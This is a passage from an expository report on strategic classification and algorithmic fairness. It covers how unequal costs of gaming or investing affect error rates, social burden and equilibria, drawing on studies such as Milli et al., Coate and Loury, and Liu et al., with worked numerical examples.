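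Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that when there are several features, even a small mistake about their relative costs can make a classifier that is perfect under the assumed costs do no better than chance under the true ones. This is a worst-case result. They construct a population where it happens for any two different sets of relative costs. In the one-score example, the damage grows in proportion to the mistake.

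Researchers can measure the costs of changing behavior, with effort. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built a smartphone app that recorded how 1,557 people in Kenya used their phones, much as lenders there do to score borrowers. Each week the app offered randomly chosen payments for changing one behavior. Paying one cent per text led to about 24 more texts, while paying one cent per weekend call to a stranger led to about one more such call. The researchers then paid people for looking like, say, a high earner. When participants could see the rule, the predictive performance of standard methods fell by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for a rule that allowed for the measured costs. They have since revised the paper as *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

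However, measured costs may change in response to the rule itself. *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets* (Sommer, Hikri and colleagues, 2025) models sellers who set the price of each feature after seeing how much the classifier rewards it. Raising the cutoff then has a limited effect because prices adjust.

As an extreme case of the numerical example, suppose that members of A will pay up to $1,000 for acceptance, members of B will pay up to $500, and sellers can supply points at no cost. With a cutoff of 70, sellers earn the most by charging about $14 a point. Every member of A can then afford to reach 70, and so can members of B who start at 35 or more. If the institution raises the cutoff to 80, the price falls to $12.50 and all of A still gets in, so no cutoff classifies A correctly any more. Real prices would fall less because tutors' hours are not free to supply, but an institution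 that takes last year's price as fixed will still underestimate how far people can move. Sommer and colleagues also find that classifiers trained for accuracy in such markets tend to favor people with larger budgets.

Prices may also respond to an institution's decisions with a delay. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of colleges that made admissions tests optional during the pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell in the following years, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. In the paper's simulations, an institution that plans for such shifts is somewhat less accurate in the first year but makes fewer mistakes overall, partly because its early choice makes later gaming more expensive. The model has one population with the same costs for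 everyone, so the results don't show which group would benefit.

Applicants can misjudge the rule too, as in the model of Avasarala and colleagues. A qualified member of A who thinks the cutoff is 62 when it is 65 will raise their score only to 62 and be rejected, a false rejection in a group that would otherwise have none.

### If the other assumptions fail

The result also assumes that all score changes are gaming. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, point out that most models of strategic classification make the same assumption, which fixes the number of qualified people in each group. If anyone who raises her score to 50 instead becomes qualified, a cutoff of 50 accepts every qualified person and no one else. It accepts 70% of A and 60% of B. The difference in costs no longer affects the error rates, but it still affects who is accepted.

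Even pure gaming does not reduce accuracy if qualified people can do it more easily than unqualified people. Björkegren and colleagues show in a simulation that manipulation can improve predictions when ease of manipulation is correlated with the outcome. In the example, if each added point cost qualified people 0.05 and unqualified people 0.10, regardless of group, every cutoff above 60 and up to 70 would classify everyone correctly. Unequal costs cause errors in Hu and colleagues' model because they depend on group membership, which does not indicate whether an individual is qualified.

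If the institution could use group membership, or any other information that revealed what an applicant pays per point, it would set a cutoff of 70 for A and 60 for B and make no errors. Hu and colleagues rule out separate cutoffs for each group because institutions can rarely apply different rules to protected groups.

The assumption that B's true threshold is no higher than A's can also be false. If members of B were qualified only at 65 or above and members of A at 50 or above, the perfect cutoffs would be 75 for B and 70 for A. With a shared cutoff of 72, the institution would wrongly reject members of A who started between 50 and 52, and wrongly accept members of B who started between 62 and 65. In this example, the errors reverse direction once B's threshold exceeds A's by more than 10 points, which is the difference between the two groups' reaches.

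Finally, A may have the lower cost for some changes and B for others, in which case which group has the lower cost overall depends on the weights the institution chooses. Suppose the score is the sum of test marks and activities. Each mark costs A 0.05 and each activity costs A 0.20, and these costs are reversed for B. Both groups can gain 20 points, and a cutoff of 70 produces no errors. If the institution then counts each mark as half a point, A can gain only 10 points, while B can still gain 20. Provided that 50 points still mark a qualified person, the false acceptances are now in B and the false rejections in A.

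The Kenyan study can't show how often this happens, because its estimates rule out such reversals by assumption. Björkegren and colleagues let people differ only in a single gaming ability, which scales the cost of changing any behavior by the same factor. Their model does let costs vary between individuals, whereas Hu and colleagues give all members of a group the same costs. Suppose that a quarter of each group faces the other group's costs. With a cutoff of 65, the institution still misclassifies 5% of each group, but now 3.75% of A is wrongly accepted and 1.25% is wrongly rejected, and these shares are reversed in B.

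## How much more must qualified people in the higher-cost group pay?

At a cutoff of 60, the numerical example satisfies statistical equal opportunity because every qualified applicant is accepted, but acceptance rates don't show how much more applicants in group B pay. An applicant who starts at 55 pays 0.25 to reach the cutoff in group A and 0.50 in group B. One who starts at 50 pays 0.50 in A and 1.00 in B. Acceptance is worth only 1.00, so in B she would have been just as well off being rejected without paying.

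### Social burden and social gap

Milli and colleagues start with a single person and ask for the least she would have to spend to reach features that the classifier accepts. The answer is zero if it accepts her as she is. The *social burden* of a classifier is the average of this least cost over everyone who is truly qualified:

social burden = E[least cost of being accepted | truly qualified].

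The *social gap* is group B's burden minus group A's. Milli and colleagues give two reasons to worry about a large gap. Some qualified members of B will not try for a positive classification, and those who get one may stay at a disadvantage because of what they spent, for example if they are still paying off student loans.

Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, split the burden into two factors:

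social burden = (share of qualified people who start below the cutoff) × (average least cost among them).

With a cutoff of 70, 40% of the qualified people in each group start below it. They are ten points short on average, and making up those points costs an average of 0.50 in A and 1.00 in B. Multiplying the share by the average cost gives burdens of 0.20 in A and 0.40 in B. If nobody changed anything, the classifier would reject the same share of qualified people in both groups, so equal opportunity holds before anyone reacts, and the whole gap in burden comes from the difference in cost. Barrainkua and colleagues point out that equal true positive rates do not guarantee a small gap in burden.

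### Why guarding against gaming raises the burden

In the example, an institution that ignores gaming sets the cutoff at 50, and no qualified person has to pay anything. If an institution raises the cutoff to keep unqualified people out, qualified people who start just above 50 must pay to get the decision they already deserved.

Milli and colleagues prove that this conflict is general if the costs of changing features are *outcome monotonic*. The definition uses ℓ(x), the probability that a person with features x is truly qualified. Moving to features with the same or a lower ℓ costs nothing. Moving to a higher ℓ has a positive cost, which is greater the higher the target ℓ and the lower the starting ℓ. For example, they note that paying back loans is harder than going bankrupt.

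Someone who has to change her features will then choose ones with the lowest ℓ that the classifier accepts, because a higher ℓ would cost more. Even a complicated classifier therefore has the same effect as a single cutoff on ℓ. If false positives and false negatives are equally bad and nobody changes their features, the best cutoff is one half.

Now suppose people do respond, and the institution wants to be more accurate than a cutoff of one half allows. It has to raise the cutoff, because lowering it would add people who are more likely to be unqualified than qualified. A higher cutoff never lowers the cost of acceptance for anyone, and if it changes who gets in, it raises that cost for some qualified people. Any gain in accuracy over the non-strategic optimum therefore increases the social burden.

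The numerical example shows the rate of exchange. Suppose for the moment that everyone belongs to group A. A person who starts at s, below a cutoff t, needs 0.05 × (t − s). Averaging over qualified people, whose starting scores run from 50 to 100, gives

burden of A = 0.0005 × (t − 50)².

Raising the cutoff from 50 to 60 increases accuracy from 80% to 90% and the burden from 0 to 0.05. Raising it to 70 increases accuracy to 100% and the burden to 0.20. The second ten-point gain in accuracy adds three times as much burden as the first, because each rise in the cutoff increases the burden on people who already bear it and extends it to more people. Beyond 70, accuracy falls while the burden keeps growing.

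Milli and colleagues complain that earlier researchers considered almost only the two ends of this range, the cutoff that ignores gaming and the one that maximizes accuracy. They think the right choice often lies in between. In one of their examples, an aid organization uses a classifier to find people in need after a disaster. Those people may be unable to spend anything on proving their need, but every false claim uses up aid that someone else should have had.

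An institution may also end up in between without intending to, if it keeps adjusting its cutoff to the scores it sees instead of committing to one in advance. At a cutoff of t, the members of A who started between t − 20 and t all arrive at exactly t, and the institution can't tell them apart. It has no reason to change the cutoff as long as at least half of them are qualified, which is true for cutoffs from 60 to 70. A cutoff of 60 can therefore last, and its burden is a quarter of the burden at 70. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's choice is the best reply to the other's. Milli and colleagues prove that no such equilibrium has a higher burden than the accuracy-maximizing cutoff.

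Outcome monotonicity is a strong assumption because it implies that two sets of features that predict repayment equally well cost the same to reach, and that a person can exchange one for the other at no cost. Being added to a relative's credit card and making months of on-time payments can raise a credit score by similar amounts, but their costs are different. Where such differences exist, an institution can look for a rule that is equally accurate but less costly for qualified people.

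Later experiments suggest that such rules are often available. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, trained classifiers on credit card data with simulated responses and added a penalty for social burden to the training objective. A mild penalty reduced the burden considerably with little or no loss of accuracy. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, improved both accuracy and burden. In their model, the institution publishes several possible rules, one of which it will use, and cautious applicants change their features only if they can satisfy all of them. On artificial data designed to show the effect, a standard classifier that anticipates gaming reached 88.4% accuracy. Its only errors were rejections of qualified people, and it imposed a high burden. With three possible rules, accuracy rose to 99.2% and the burden fell.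 Simply adding rules to a list can never reduce the burden, so the improvement depended on choosing the true rule and the decoys together.

### When one group pays a multiple of the other's costs

The result for unequal costs follows in two lines. Suppose every change costs a member of B κ times what it costs a member of A, with κ above 1, and qualified people in both groups have the same distribution of features. The cheapest way to be accepted is then the same for two people with the same features, but the one in B pays κ times as much for it. Averaging over qualified people gives

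burden of B = κ × burden of A,

social gap = (κ − 1) × burden of A.

A's burden never falls as the cutoff rises, so the gap never falls either. In the example κ is 2, so the gap equals A's burden.

| Cutoff | Burden of A | Burden of B | Social gap | Accuracy, both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85% |
| 60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 65 | 0.1125 | 0.225 | 0.1125 | 95% |
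| 70 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 95% |
| 80 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 85% |

When the two groups are equal in size, raising the cutoff from 60 to 70 leaves accuracy unchanged but quadruples both groups' burdens and the gap between them. An institution that counts the two kinds of mistake equally could therefore choose 60 and greatly reduce the burden on applicants at no loss to itself.

A stricter cutoff widens the difference between the two groups' burdens, but B's burden is still twice A's at every cutoff above 50. Whether a stricter cutoff increases inequality therefore depends on whether one compares amounts or proportions. Amounts seem the better choice here, because a qualified person in B has little reason to complain about a tiny burden, even if it is twice A's.

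B's cost does not have to be a constant multiple of A's. Hu and colleagues also have a weaker cost condition, in which any improvement costs B at least as much as it costs A. Under that condition, the extra cost to a member of B of reaching the cutoff never shrinks as the cutoff rises.

The meaning of κ is less clear. Milli and colleagues illustrate it with universities that gave new parents of either sex an extra year before the decision on tenure, a permanent post. The difference between men's and women's tenure rates grew, apparently because fathers did more research in that year than mothers, who did more of the childcare. In that case, the same output was in fact harder for one group to produce. But κ can also be 2 merely because acceptance is worth half as much to B. The social gap at a cutoff of 70 is then 0.20, although nobody in B pays more or suffers more from paying.

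### The credit score case study

Milli and colleagues tested their theorems on American credit scores from 2003, which Hardt and colleagues had prepared for their paper on equal opportunity. The Federal Reserve had assembled the sample of 301,536 people for a report to Congress, and it had scores for only 232,467 of them. Milli and colleagues mistakenly give the larger figure as the number of scores. Their case study compares white people (group A) with black people (group B). *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models*, a 2021 paper that uses the same data, puts the sizes of these groups at 133,165 and 18,274. The public files contain totals for each race and each band of scores, as *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) explains, so researchers don't have the individual records.

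The true label is 0 for anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months, and 1 for everyone else. Milli and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 100, which turns 620, a common cutoff for loans at the best interest rates, into 58. They found that the chance of repayment rises steadily with the score. They also found that black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, across the whole range.

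They had no data on what anyone pays to raise a score. They assumed a constant cost of α per point for white borrowers and κα for black borrowers, and tried different values of both. With costs of this form, the social gap at a cutoff t is

α × [κ × (average shortfall in B) − (average shortfall in A)],

where the shortfall is the number of points that a borrower who repays lacks to reach t, or zero if she lacks none. The shortfalls come from the data, while α and κ are assumptions. Doubling α doubles the gap at every cutoff, so the study can show how the gap changes with the cutoff but not how large it is.

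The gap grew with the cutoff in every case, and faster for higher values of κ. It was positive even when both groups faced the same cost per point, because black borrowers who repaid needed more points to reach the cutoff. Another theorem in the paper shows that if qualified members of B tend to start lower, the gap is positive and grows with the cutoff for a broad class of costs, including constant costs per point.

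A higher cost per point adds more to a group's burden when its members start with lower scores. Suppose that in the numerical example the qualified members of B started between 50 and 90 instead of between 50 and 100. At a cutoff of 70, their average shortfall would be 5 points, against 4 in A. At A's cost per point, the burdens would be 0.25 for B and 0.20 for A, a gap of 0.05. At B's own cost per point, its burden would be 0.50 and the gap 0.30. Most of that gap comes from B's higher cost per point, which adds 0.25 to its burden. With the original scores it added only 0.20, because B's members had fewer points to gain.

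The case study treats the 2003 scores as if nobody had yet reacted to any cutoff, although lenders had been using credit scores for years and some borrowers had presumably been improving theirs. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) looks for signs of this in the same data. If people played best responses to a cutoff of 620, many scores would bunch at exactly 620 and there would be a gap just below, but the distribution shows neither. Lenders also use other information, and not all have the same cutoff, which may blur the pattern, but Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that best responses to a single cutoff can't have produced these scores. Scores do bunch at a cutoff when somebody controls them exactly. Marks on New York's school-leaving exams bunched at the pass line while teachers could nudge pupils over it, until a grading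 reform ended the pattern.

An institution that expects perfect gaming protects itself against more gaming than it will see, which can raise the burden on qualified people. Jagadeesan and colleagues compare perfect gaming, where everyone best responds, with every other pattern of behavior in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth to them and a lower cutoff never turns an acceptance into a rejection. They prove that, under mild conditions, an institution that assumes best responses chooses a cutoff at least as high as it would if it assumed any of the alternatives, and so imposes at least as high a burden.

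Suppose again that everyone belongs to group A, but 60% of people never change their features. A cutoff of 70 would wrongly reject 12% of all applicants, those who start between 50 and 70 and stay there. A cutoff of 50 would wrongly accept only 8%, those who start between 30 and 50 and do move. The lower cutoff is more accurate and imposes no burden. An institution that wrongly assumed that everyone best-responds would choose 70 and impose a burden of 0.20.

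### Costs that nobody would pay

At a cutoff of 70, a member of B who starts at 52 would need to spend 1.80 to get in. She does not try, but the social burden still counts the 1.80. Hikri and Rosenfeld, who use the measure, note that it includes "theoretical costs" above what anyone would pay. In the example, people who never try account for 0.30 of B's burden of 0.40 at this cutoff.

Counting only actual spending would be worse. The table shows average spending per qualified person and the average net benefit, which is the value of acceptance to those who get it minus what they spend.

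| Cutoff | Spending, A | Spending, B | Net benefit, A | Net benefit, B | Difference in net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 65 | 0.1125 | 0.10 | 0.8875 | 0.80 | 0.0875 |
| 70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

At 70, group B spends half as much as group A and looks like the fortunate one, but only because a fifth of its qualified members have given up. (The name "social burden" is no guarantee against this problem. Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, use it for the average amount that all members of a group spend, qualified or not, which at this cutoff is 0.10 in A and 0.05 in B.)

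Net benefit, which Milli and colleagues call *social utility*, is the main alternative they discuss to their own measure. Someone who gives up loses exactly the value of acceptance, so the average net benefit equals 1 minus the social burden with every individual cost capped at 1. With this cap, the difference between the groups is still never negative, but it need not keep growing as the cutoff rises. In the table it stops growing at 0.10. If the scale went beyond 100 and the institution set its cutoff at 120, nobody in either group would try and the difference would be zero, while the social gap would have reached 2.25.

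Milli and colleagues prefer the uncapped burden because it depends only on costs, starting scores and the cutoff, so it describes the barrier correctly even when people misjudge the rule. Net benefit is meaningful only if applicants respond as the model predicts, which Milli and colleagues doubt. The uncapped burden is therefore good for comparing barriers, but it is a less convincing measure of harm. A person who would have to spend 1.80 and a person who would have to spend 5 are both rejected, and a few people far below the cutoff can dominate the average. For strict cutoffs, the capped figure better shows how much worse off group B is.

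Both measures leave out unqualified people. Milli and colleagues do this because a positive decision can hurt someone who isn't ready for it, though they show that their main results would still hold if the average covered everyone. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models this harm with the same credit data, assuming that a default lowers a borrower's score by 150 points and a repayment raises it by 75. On those figures, a loan lowers the expected score of anyone whose chance of repaying is below two thirds, so making such loans easier to get would not help them. In the numerical example, including everyone would also raise A's burden at a cutoff of 70 from 0.20 to 1.225, mostly because of people who are far from qualified. The case for leaving unqualified people out is weaker when the money they spend can make them qualified, and Milli and colleagues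 accept that a burden on qualified people may then be justified.

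## What changes when the investment makes people qualified?

If all spending is gaming, a classifier affects who gets in but not how many people are qualified. But a course that teaches an applicant to program adds a qualified person to the population, and whether she takes it depends on how the classifier would treat her afterwards. The share of qualified people in a group, its *base rate*, therefore depends partly on the classifier.

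### The decision to invest

In the usual model, each person decides whether to become qualified before she knows her score. If she invests, her chance of acceptance is her group's true positive rate. If she doesn't, it is the false positive rate. She therefore invests if

stakes × (true positive rate − false positive rate) > cost.

The false positive rate matters because someone who may well get in anyway has less reason to pay. Costs vary within a group, so write G(c) for the share of its members whose cost is below c. Then

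base rate = G(stakes × (true positive rate − false positive rate)).

Suppose a lender accepts 80% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would not. If being accepted is worth 1, investing is worth 0.5, because it raises the chance of acceptance from 30% to 80%. If costs in group A are spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of its members invest. If costs in group B are spread evenly between 0 and 2, only a quarter do. Even with a perfect classifier, which would make investing worth 1, everyone in A would invest but only half of B would.

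Statistical equal opportunity holds in this example because both groups have a true positive rate of 80%. The members of B who found the investment too expensive are unqualified, so rejecting them does not count as an error.

A lower cutoff always reduces the social burden, but it can weaken the incentive to invest. If a lender accepted everyone, its true positive rate and false positive rate would both be 100%, and nobody would have a reason to invest. Rejecting everyone would also remove the incentive, which is greatest at a cutoff somewhere in between.

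As with gaming, halving the stakes has the same effect as doubling every cost. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (2025) models candidates from different socioeconomic groups who expect different benefits from being selected, partly because AI tools give them personalized career or salary advice. Even if selection depends on merit alone, the group that expects a smaller benefit makes less effort.

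### Less accurate measurement

A classifier can discourage one group from investing even if costs and stakes are identical. Suppose both groups' costs run from 0 to 1, but the lender's score is less informative about B, so the lender accepts 65% of B's qualified members and 45% of its unqualified members. Investing then raises a B member's chance of acceptance by only 20 percentage points, and 20% of B invests, compared with 50% of A. *Comparing Fairness Criteria Based on Social Outcome* (Komiyama and Shimao, 2018) gives an extreme case in which the score is almost pure noise for one group and hardly anyone in that group invests.

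Equal true positive rates do not prevent this gap in investment. If the lender accepted 80% of qualified people in both groups, but 30% of unqualified people in A and 60% in B, the same gap would appear. Equalized odds prevents it by also equalizing the false positive rates. Komiyama and Shimao prove that both groups then invest at the same rate if their costs are alike.

Equalizing the error rates can substantially reduce total welfare, the combined gains of the employer and the applicants, when the only way to do it is to use less of the information about the group that the classifier measures better. Komiyama and Shimao simulated an employer with survey data on 2,028 white and 782 black Americans, counting people with a school grade average of at least 3.0 as qualified. Their classifier predicted grades more accurately for white people. When the employer chose a separate cutoff for each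 group to maximize profit, the groups' investment rates differed by 9.8 percentage points. Equalized odds removed this gap but reduced total welfare by about 40%.

### Groups that differ only in what employers believe

These models build on an older economic model. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, asked whether two groups with identical investment costs and equally accurate tests could end up with different skills. In their model, employers see each worker's group and a noisy signal, such as a test result or an interview, and decide who gets the better of two jobs. They set a standard for each group based on the share of its members they believe are qualified. Workers anticipate that standard and decide whether to invest in becoming qualified. In equilibrium, the share of each group that invests matches the share employers believed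 was qualified.

An example with invented figures, based on one in the paper, shows how. A test has three possible results. Of qualified workers, 40% pass and 60% get an unclear result. Of unqualified workers, 80% fail and 20% get an unclear result. The stakes are 1, and costs run from 0 to 1 in both groups. An unqualified hire loses the employer three times as much as a qualified hire brings in, so hiring workers with unclear results is profitable only if at least three quarters of them are qualified, which requires at least half the group to be qualified.

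Suppose employers think well of a group and hire people with unclear test results. The true positive rate is then 100%, the false positive rate is 20%, and 80% of the group invests. If employers think badly of the group, they hire only those who pass. The true positive rate is then 40%, the false positive rate is zero, and 40% of the group invests. Experience confirms the employers' belief in both cases, so they can think well of group A and badly of group B indefinitely.

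Workers and employers both do worse under the bad belief. A worker's average net gain is 0.08 instead of 0.52. If a qualified hire brings in 1, the employer's profit per applicant is 0.16 instead of 0.68. No single employer can fix this. Workers don't know which employer they will meet, so one lenient employer among many barely changes their incentive to invest.

A rule that employers must hire from both groups at the same rate may lead group B to invest less. Suppose B makes up 10% of workers. Employers lose less by hiring some members of B who failed the test than by turning away members of A with unclear results, 92% of whom are qualified. B's members then have less reason to invest, since they may get the job even if they fail. In the example, employers hire three quarters of B's members who fail, and B's investment rate falls from 40% to 20%. Coate and Loury call this a *patronizing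 equilibrium*. They also describe conditions that rule it out, such as a test that reveals little about who invested.

Their result depends on how employers learn about workers. Echenique and Li (2022), in *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination*, let an employer choose how closely to examine two workers competing for one promotion. Close examination takes attention, so an employer who expects one worker to try harder does best to favor that worker unless the other is clearly better. In their numerical example, extra effort raises the favored worker's chance of promotion by 9.8 percentage points and the other's by 8.1. If the cost of effort, as a share of the promotion's value, falls between those figures, only the favored worker makes the effort, as the employer expected. Unequal measurement and unequal investment then sustain each other, even though the workers started out identical.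 In this model, requiring equal chances of promotion for both groups removes the discriminatory equilibrium without creating a patronizing one.

### Gaps in belief and gaps in cost

A gap caused by beliefs can look just like one caused by costs. The table uses the same test and adds a group whose costs range from 0 to 2.

| Costs in the group | Share investing if employers hire unclear results | Share investing if they hire only passes |
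|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 0 to 2 | 40% | 20% |

An observer who finds that 40% of a group is qualified can't tell from that figure alone whether its members face strict employers or high costs.

The two causes can also compound each other. Suppose employers begin with a good opinion of both groups, but B's costs run from 0 to 2. Only 40% of B invests, which is less than half, so employers stop hiring B's members with unclear results, and the share who invest falls to 20%. Doubling the costs has cut B's investment to a quarter of A's rate. If employers had to apply the same standard to everyone and the groups were equally large, 60% of all workers would be qualified under the lenient standard, so employers would keep it and B would stay at 40%.

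A temporary remedy can permanently close a gap in employers' beliefs. Coate and Loury propose paying members of the disadvantaged group a bonus when they get the better job. If investment costs range from 0 to 1 and employers initially reject people with unclear results, a bonus of 0.3 raises the share who invest from 40% to 52%. Employers notice that more than half are qualified and start hiring people with unclear results. The government can then withdraw the bonus, and 80% of the group will still invest. A bonus of 0.2 would raise the share only to 48%, and the share would fall back to 40% when the payments stopped.

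If costs run from 0 to 2, the bonus of 0.3 raises the share who invest from 20% to 26%, and employers stay strict. Even if employers became lenient, only 40% would invest without the bonus, and employers would become strict again. Closing a gap that results from costs therefore takes lasting support or lower costs.

Coate and Loury would rather pay a bonus to workers who get the job than subsidize employers, because a large subsidy leads employers to lower their standards so far that investing is no longer worthwhile. But the bonus is useless if employers hire nobody from the group. Subsidizing the investment itself would avoid that problem, but Coate and Loury rule it out because a government can't observe, for example, how hard someone studies at school. This objection is weaker for investments such as tuition, because a government can observe the fees.

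They also consider the case where groups have unequal costs and no one holds false beliefs. If standards are already so low that lowering them further would weaken the incentive to invest, a modest requirement to hire more of the higher-cost group widens the gap in skills while narrowing the gap in jobs.

### When the institution keeps updating its rule

*The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) extends this model to classifiers that use many features, and to groups whose qualified members have different features. For example, recommendation letters tend to emphasize different traits in equally qualified men and women. In each round, people invest according to the current rule, and the institution then picks the rule that would earn it the most from the new population. The process is in equilibrium when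 people's investment and the institution's rule stay the same from one round to the next.

If one rule could classify everybody in both groups perfectly, the only equilibrium in which anyone invests would be the best possible one, where everyone whose cost is below the stakes invests. Problems arise when each group has its own perfect rule but the institution must use the same rule for both. Suppose qualified members of A always score above 70 and unqualified members below, while in B the dividing line is 50. Scores are evenly spread on each side of the line. The groups are equally large, costs run from 0 to 1 in both, the stakes are 0.5, and the institution loses as much by accepting an unqualified person as it gains by accepting a qualified one.

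With a cutoff of 70, 50% of A and 30% of B invest. With a cutoff of 50, 36% of A and 50% of B invest. Both cutoffs are stable because each discourages investment in the group it misclassifies, which leaves the institution with less to gain by changing the cutoff. A cutoff of about 58 would give both groups a rate of 42%, but this equilibrium is unstable. At that rate, the institution would earn the same from any cutoff between 50 and 70, so the smallest change in either group's base rate would lead it to move to 50 or 70 and stay there.

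Liu and colleagues find the same pattern in a model with several features, in which neither group has an inherent advantage. If the institution gains more from accepting a qualified person than it loses from accepting an unqualified one, it adopts the rule that perfectly classifies whichever group has more qualified members. That group keeps investing and the other falls behind. If the institution loses more than it gains, it adopts the rule that perfectly classifies the group with fewer qualified members. That group then invests more and overtakes the other, so the institution switches rules and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

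### Unequal costs, subsidies and separate classifiers

In the model with several features, unequal costs can determine which group the rule classifies more accurately. Suppose the stakes are 0.8, the groups are equally large, and a rule that is perfect for one group has a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 25% in the other. The institution cares more about finding qualified people than about avoiding unqualified ones. The table shows the stable outcomes, with group A's costs always ranging from 0 to 1.

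| B's costs | Rule in use | Share of A investing | Share of B investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | perfect for A | 80% | 40% |
| 0 to 1 | perfect for B | 40% | 80% |
| 0 to 2.5 | perfect for A | 80% | 16% |
| 0 to 1.6, after a subsidy | perfect for A | 80% | 25% |
| 0 to 1.6, after a subsidy | perfect for B | 40% | 50% |
| 0 to 2.5 | separate rules | 80% | 32% |
| 0 to 1.6, after a subsidy | separate rules | 80% | 50% |

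When B's costs run up to 2.5, the institution would not keep the rule that suits B. Only 32% of B would invest under that rule, compared with 40% of A, so the institution would return to the rule that suits A. Under A's rule, B's investment rate is only a fifth of A's, although its costs are two and a half times as high, because the classifier is also less accurate for B's members.

A subsidy that lowers B's costs raises its investment rate under either rule. It also makes the rule that suits B stable again, and that rule would leave A worse off. Which rule the institution settles on depends on where the process starts, so a subsidy introduced while it is using A's rule may not dislodge that rule. Liu and colleagues stress that these subsidies pay for becoming qualified. A subsidy for gaming can leave the group that receives it worse off.

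Separate classifiers remove the part of the gap that comes from misjudging B, doubling B's rate from 16% to 32% without making A worse off. The rest of the gap comes from costs, and only lowering the cost of investment can close it.

This favorable result assumes a perfect rule for each group. Without one, a group can have several equilibria of its own, as in Coate and Loury's example, and a separate classifier may keep it in a bad one. A group that starts with few qualified members gets a strict rule and continues to have few, whereas a common rule set mainly by the other group might have encouraged its members to invest.

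Liu and colleagues illustrated this with the 2003 credit scores that Milli and colleagues also used. In one simulation, separate classifiers raised the share of white and Asian people who invested and lowered it for black and Hispanic people, each by less than 3 percentage points. When the cost distributions were chosen to produce several equilibria, the effects were large and depended on the starting point.

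In another simulation, the researchers lowered the average cost of investment for black people and left it at 0.6 for everyone else. The subsidy raised the group's investment rate, but a very large subsidy reduced the rates of other groups, and the subsidized group's own rate began to fall once its average cost dropped below 0.35. With an average cost of 0.30 and separate classifiers, the process cycled instead of settling. The paper proves only that a better equilibrium exists after a subsidy, not that the population will reach it.

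Liu and colleagues took the scores from real borrowers but invented the costs and the responses to them, and they warn against reading the simulations as policy advice. They also acknowledge that effort does not guarantee a good outcome, since a capable business owner may default because of an economic shock. The institution in their model knows the error rates for the whole population, whereas a real lender observes repayment only for people it has lent to.

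### A rule that aims for the most compliance

A court or a tax authority may care more about how people behave than about making good decisions about them, which has been the institution's aim so far. In *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020) study a court whose only aim is to minimize crime. People decide whether to break the law, and the court sees a noisy signal of what each person did. The groups face different costs of obeying the law, for example because one has worse legal jobs available. In this report's terms, a person who obeys the law is qualified, and acquittal is the positive classification.

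Jung and colleagues prove that if the signals are alike across groups, the best rule has the same true and false positive rates in both. Compliance in each group is G(stakes × (true positive rate − false positive rate)), with a different G for each group. G never falls as the difference between the two rates grows, so the court should make that difference as large as it can. To do so, it accepts exactly those signals that are more common among people who comply than among people who don't. This rule doesn't depend on the cost distributions, which only determine how many people respond to the incentive.

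Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, centered on 70 for people who comply and on 50 for those who don't. The two curves cross at 60, so that is the best cutoff. At that cutoff, 84% of those who comply pass, and so do 16% of those who don't. With stakes of 1 and the costs used earlier (0 to 1 in A and 0 to 2 in B), 68% of A and 34% of B comply.

If an institution wanted only to avoid mistakes and could treat the groups differently, it would replace this shared cutoff and end up with cutoffs of about 57 for A and 64 for B. More of A complies, so a member of A with a score of 60 is more likely to have complied than a member of B with the same score. Compliance would fall only slightly, to 66% in A and 33% in B, but the true positive rates would be 91% and 74%. People in B who complied would be rejected more often because others in their group had not.

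Jung and colleagues explain that group membership is informative but outside anyone's control, so a rule that uses it weakens the link between a person's actions and the decision she receives. The institution has to commit in advance to ignoring group membership, because once people have acted, using it would make the decisions more accurate.

Equal error rates still leave B with half of A's compliance rate. No rule can raise B's rate further without changing the stakes, so if the court insisted on equal compliance, it would have to weaken A's incentive until A's rate fell to B's. Penn and Patty examine giving the groups different stakes instead.

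The theorem also requires signals that are equally informative about both groups. If B's scores had a standard deviation of 20, the best cutoff would still be 60, but it would accept 69% of B's compliant members and 31% of its noncompliant members. B's compliance would drop to 19%. Equalizing the incentives would then reduce A's compliance to 38% without helping B. For bell-shaped signals like these, Jung and colleagues prove that equalizing either the false positive rates or the false negative rates does less damage than equalizing incentives, though any of these constraints leads to more crime than the best unconstrained rule.

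They suggest using unequal error rates as a diagnostic. If an institution has chosen the rule that best encourages compliance and the error rates still differ, the problem is how it gathers information about the groups, and that should be fixed before anyone adjusts the classifier. The suggestion suits courts and regulators better than lenders. A lender that maximizes profit has reason to choose a different rule, and unequal error rates would then be weak evidence about the quality of its data.

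## What could equal opportunity mean when costs differ?

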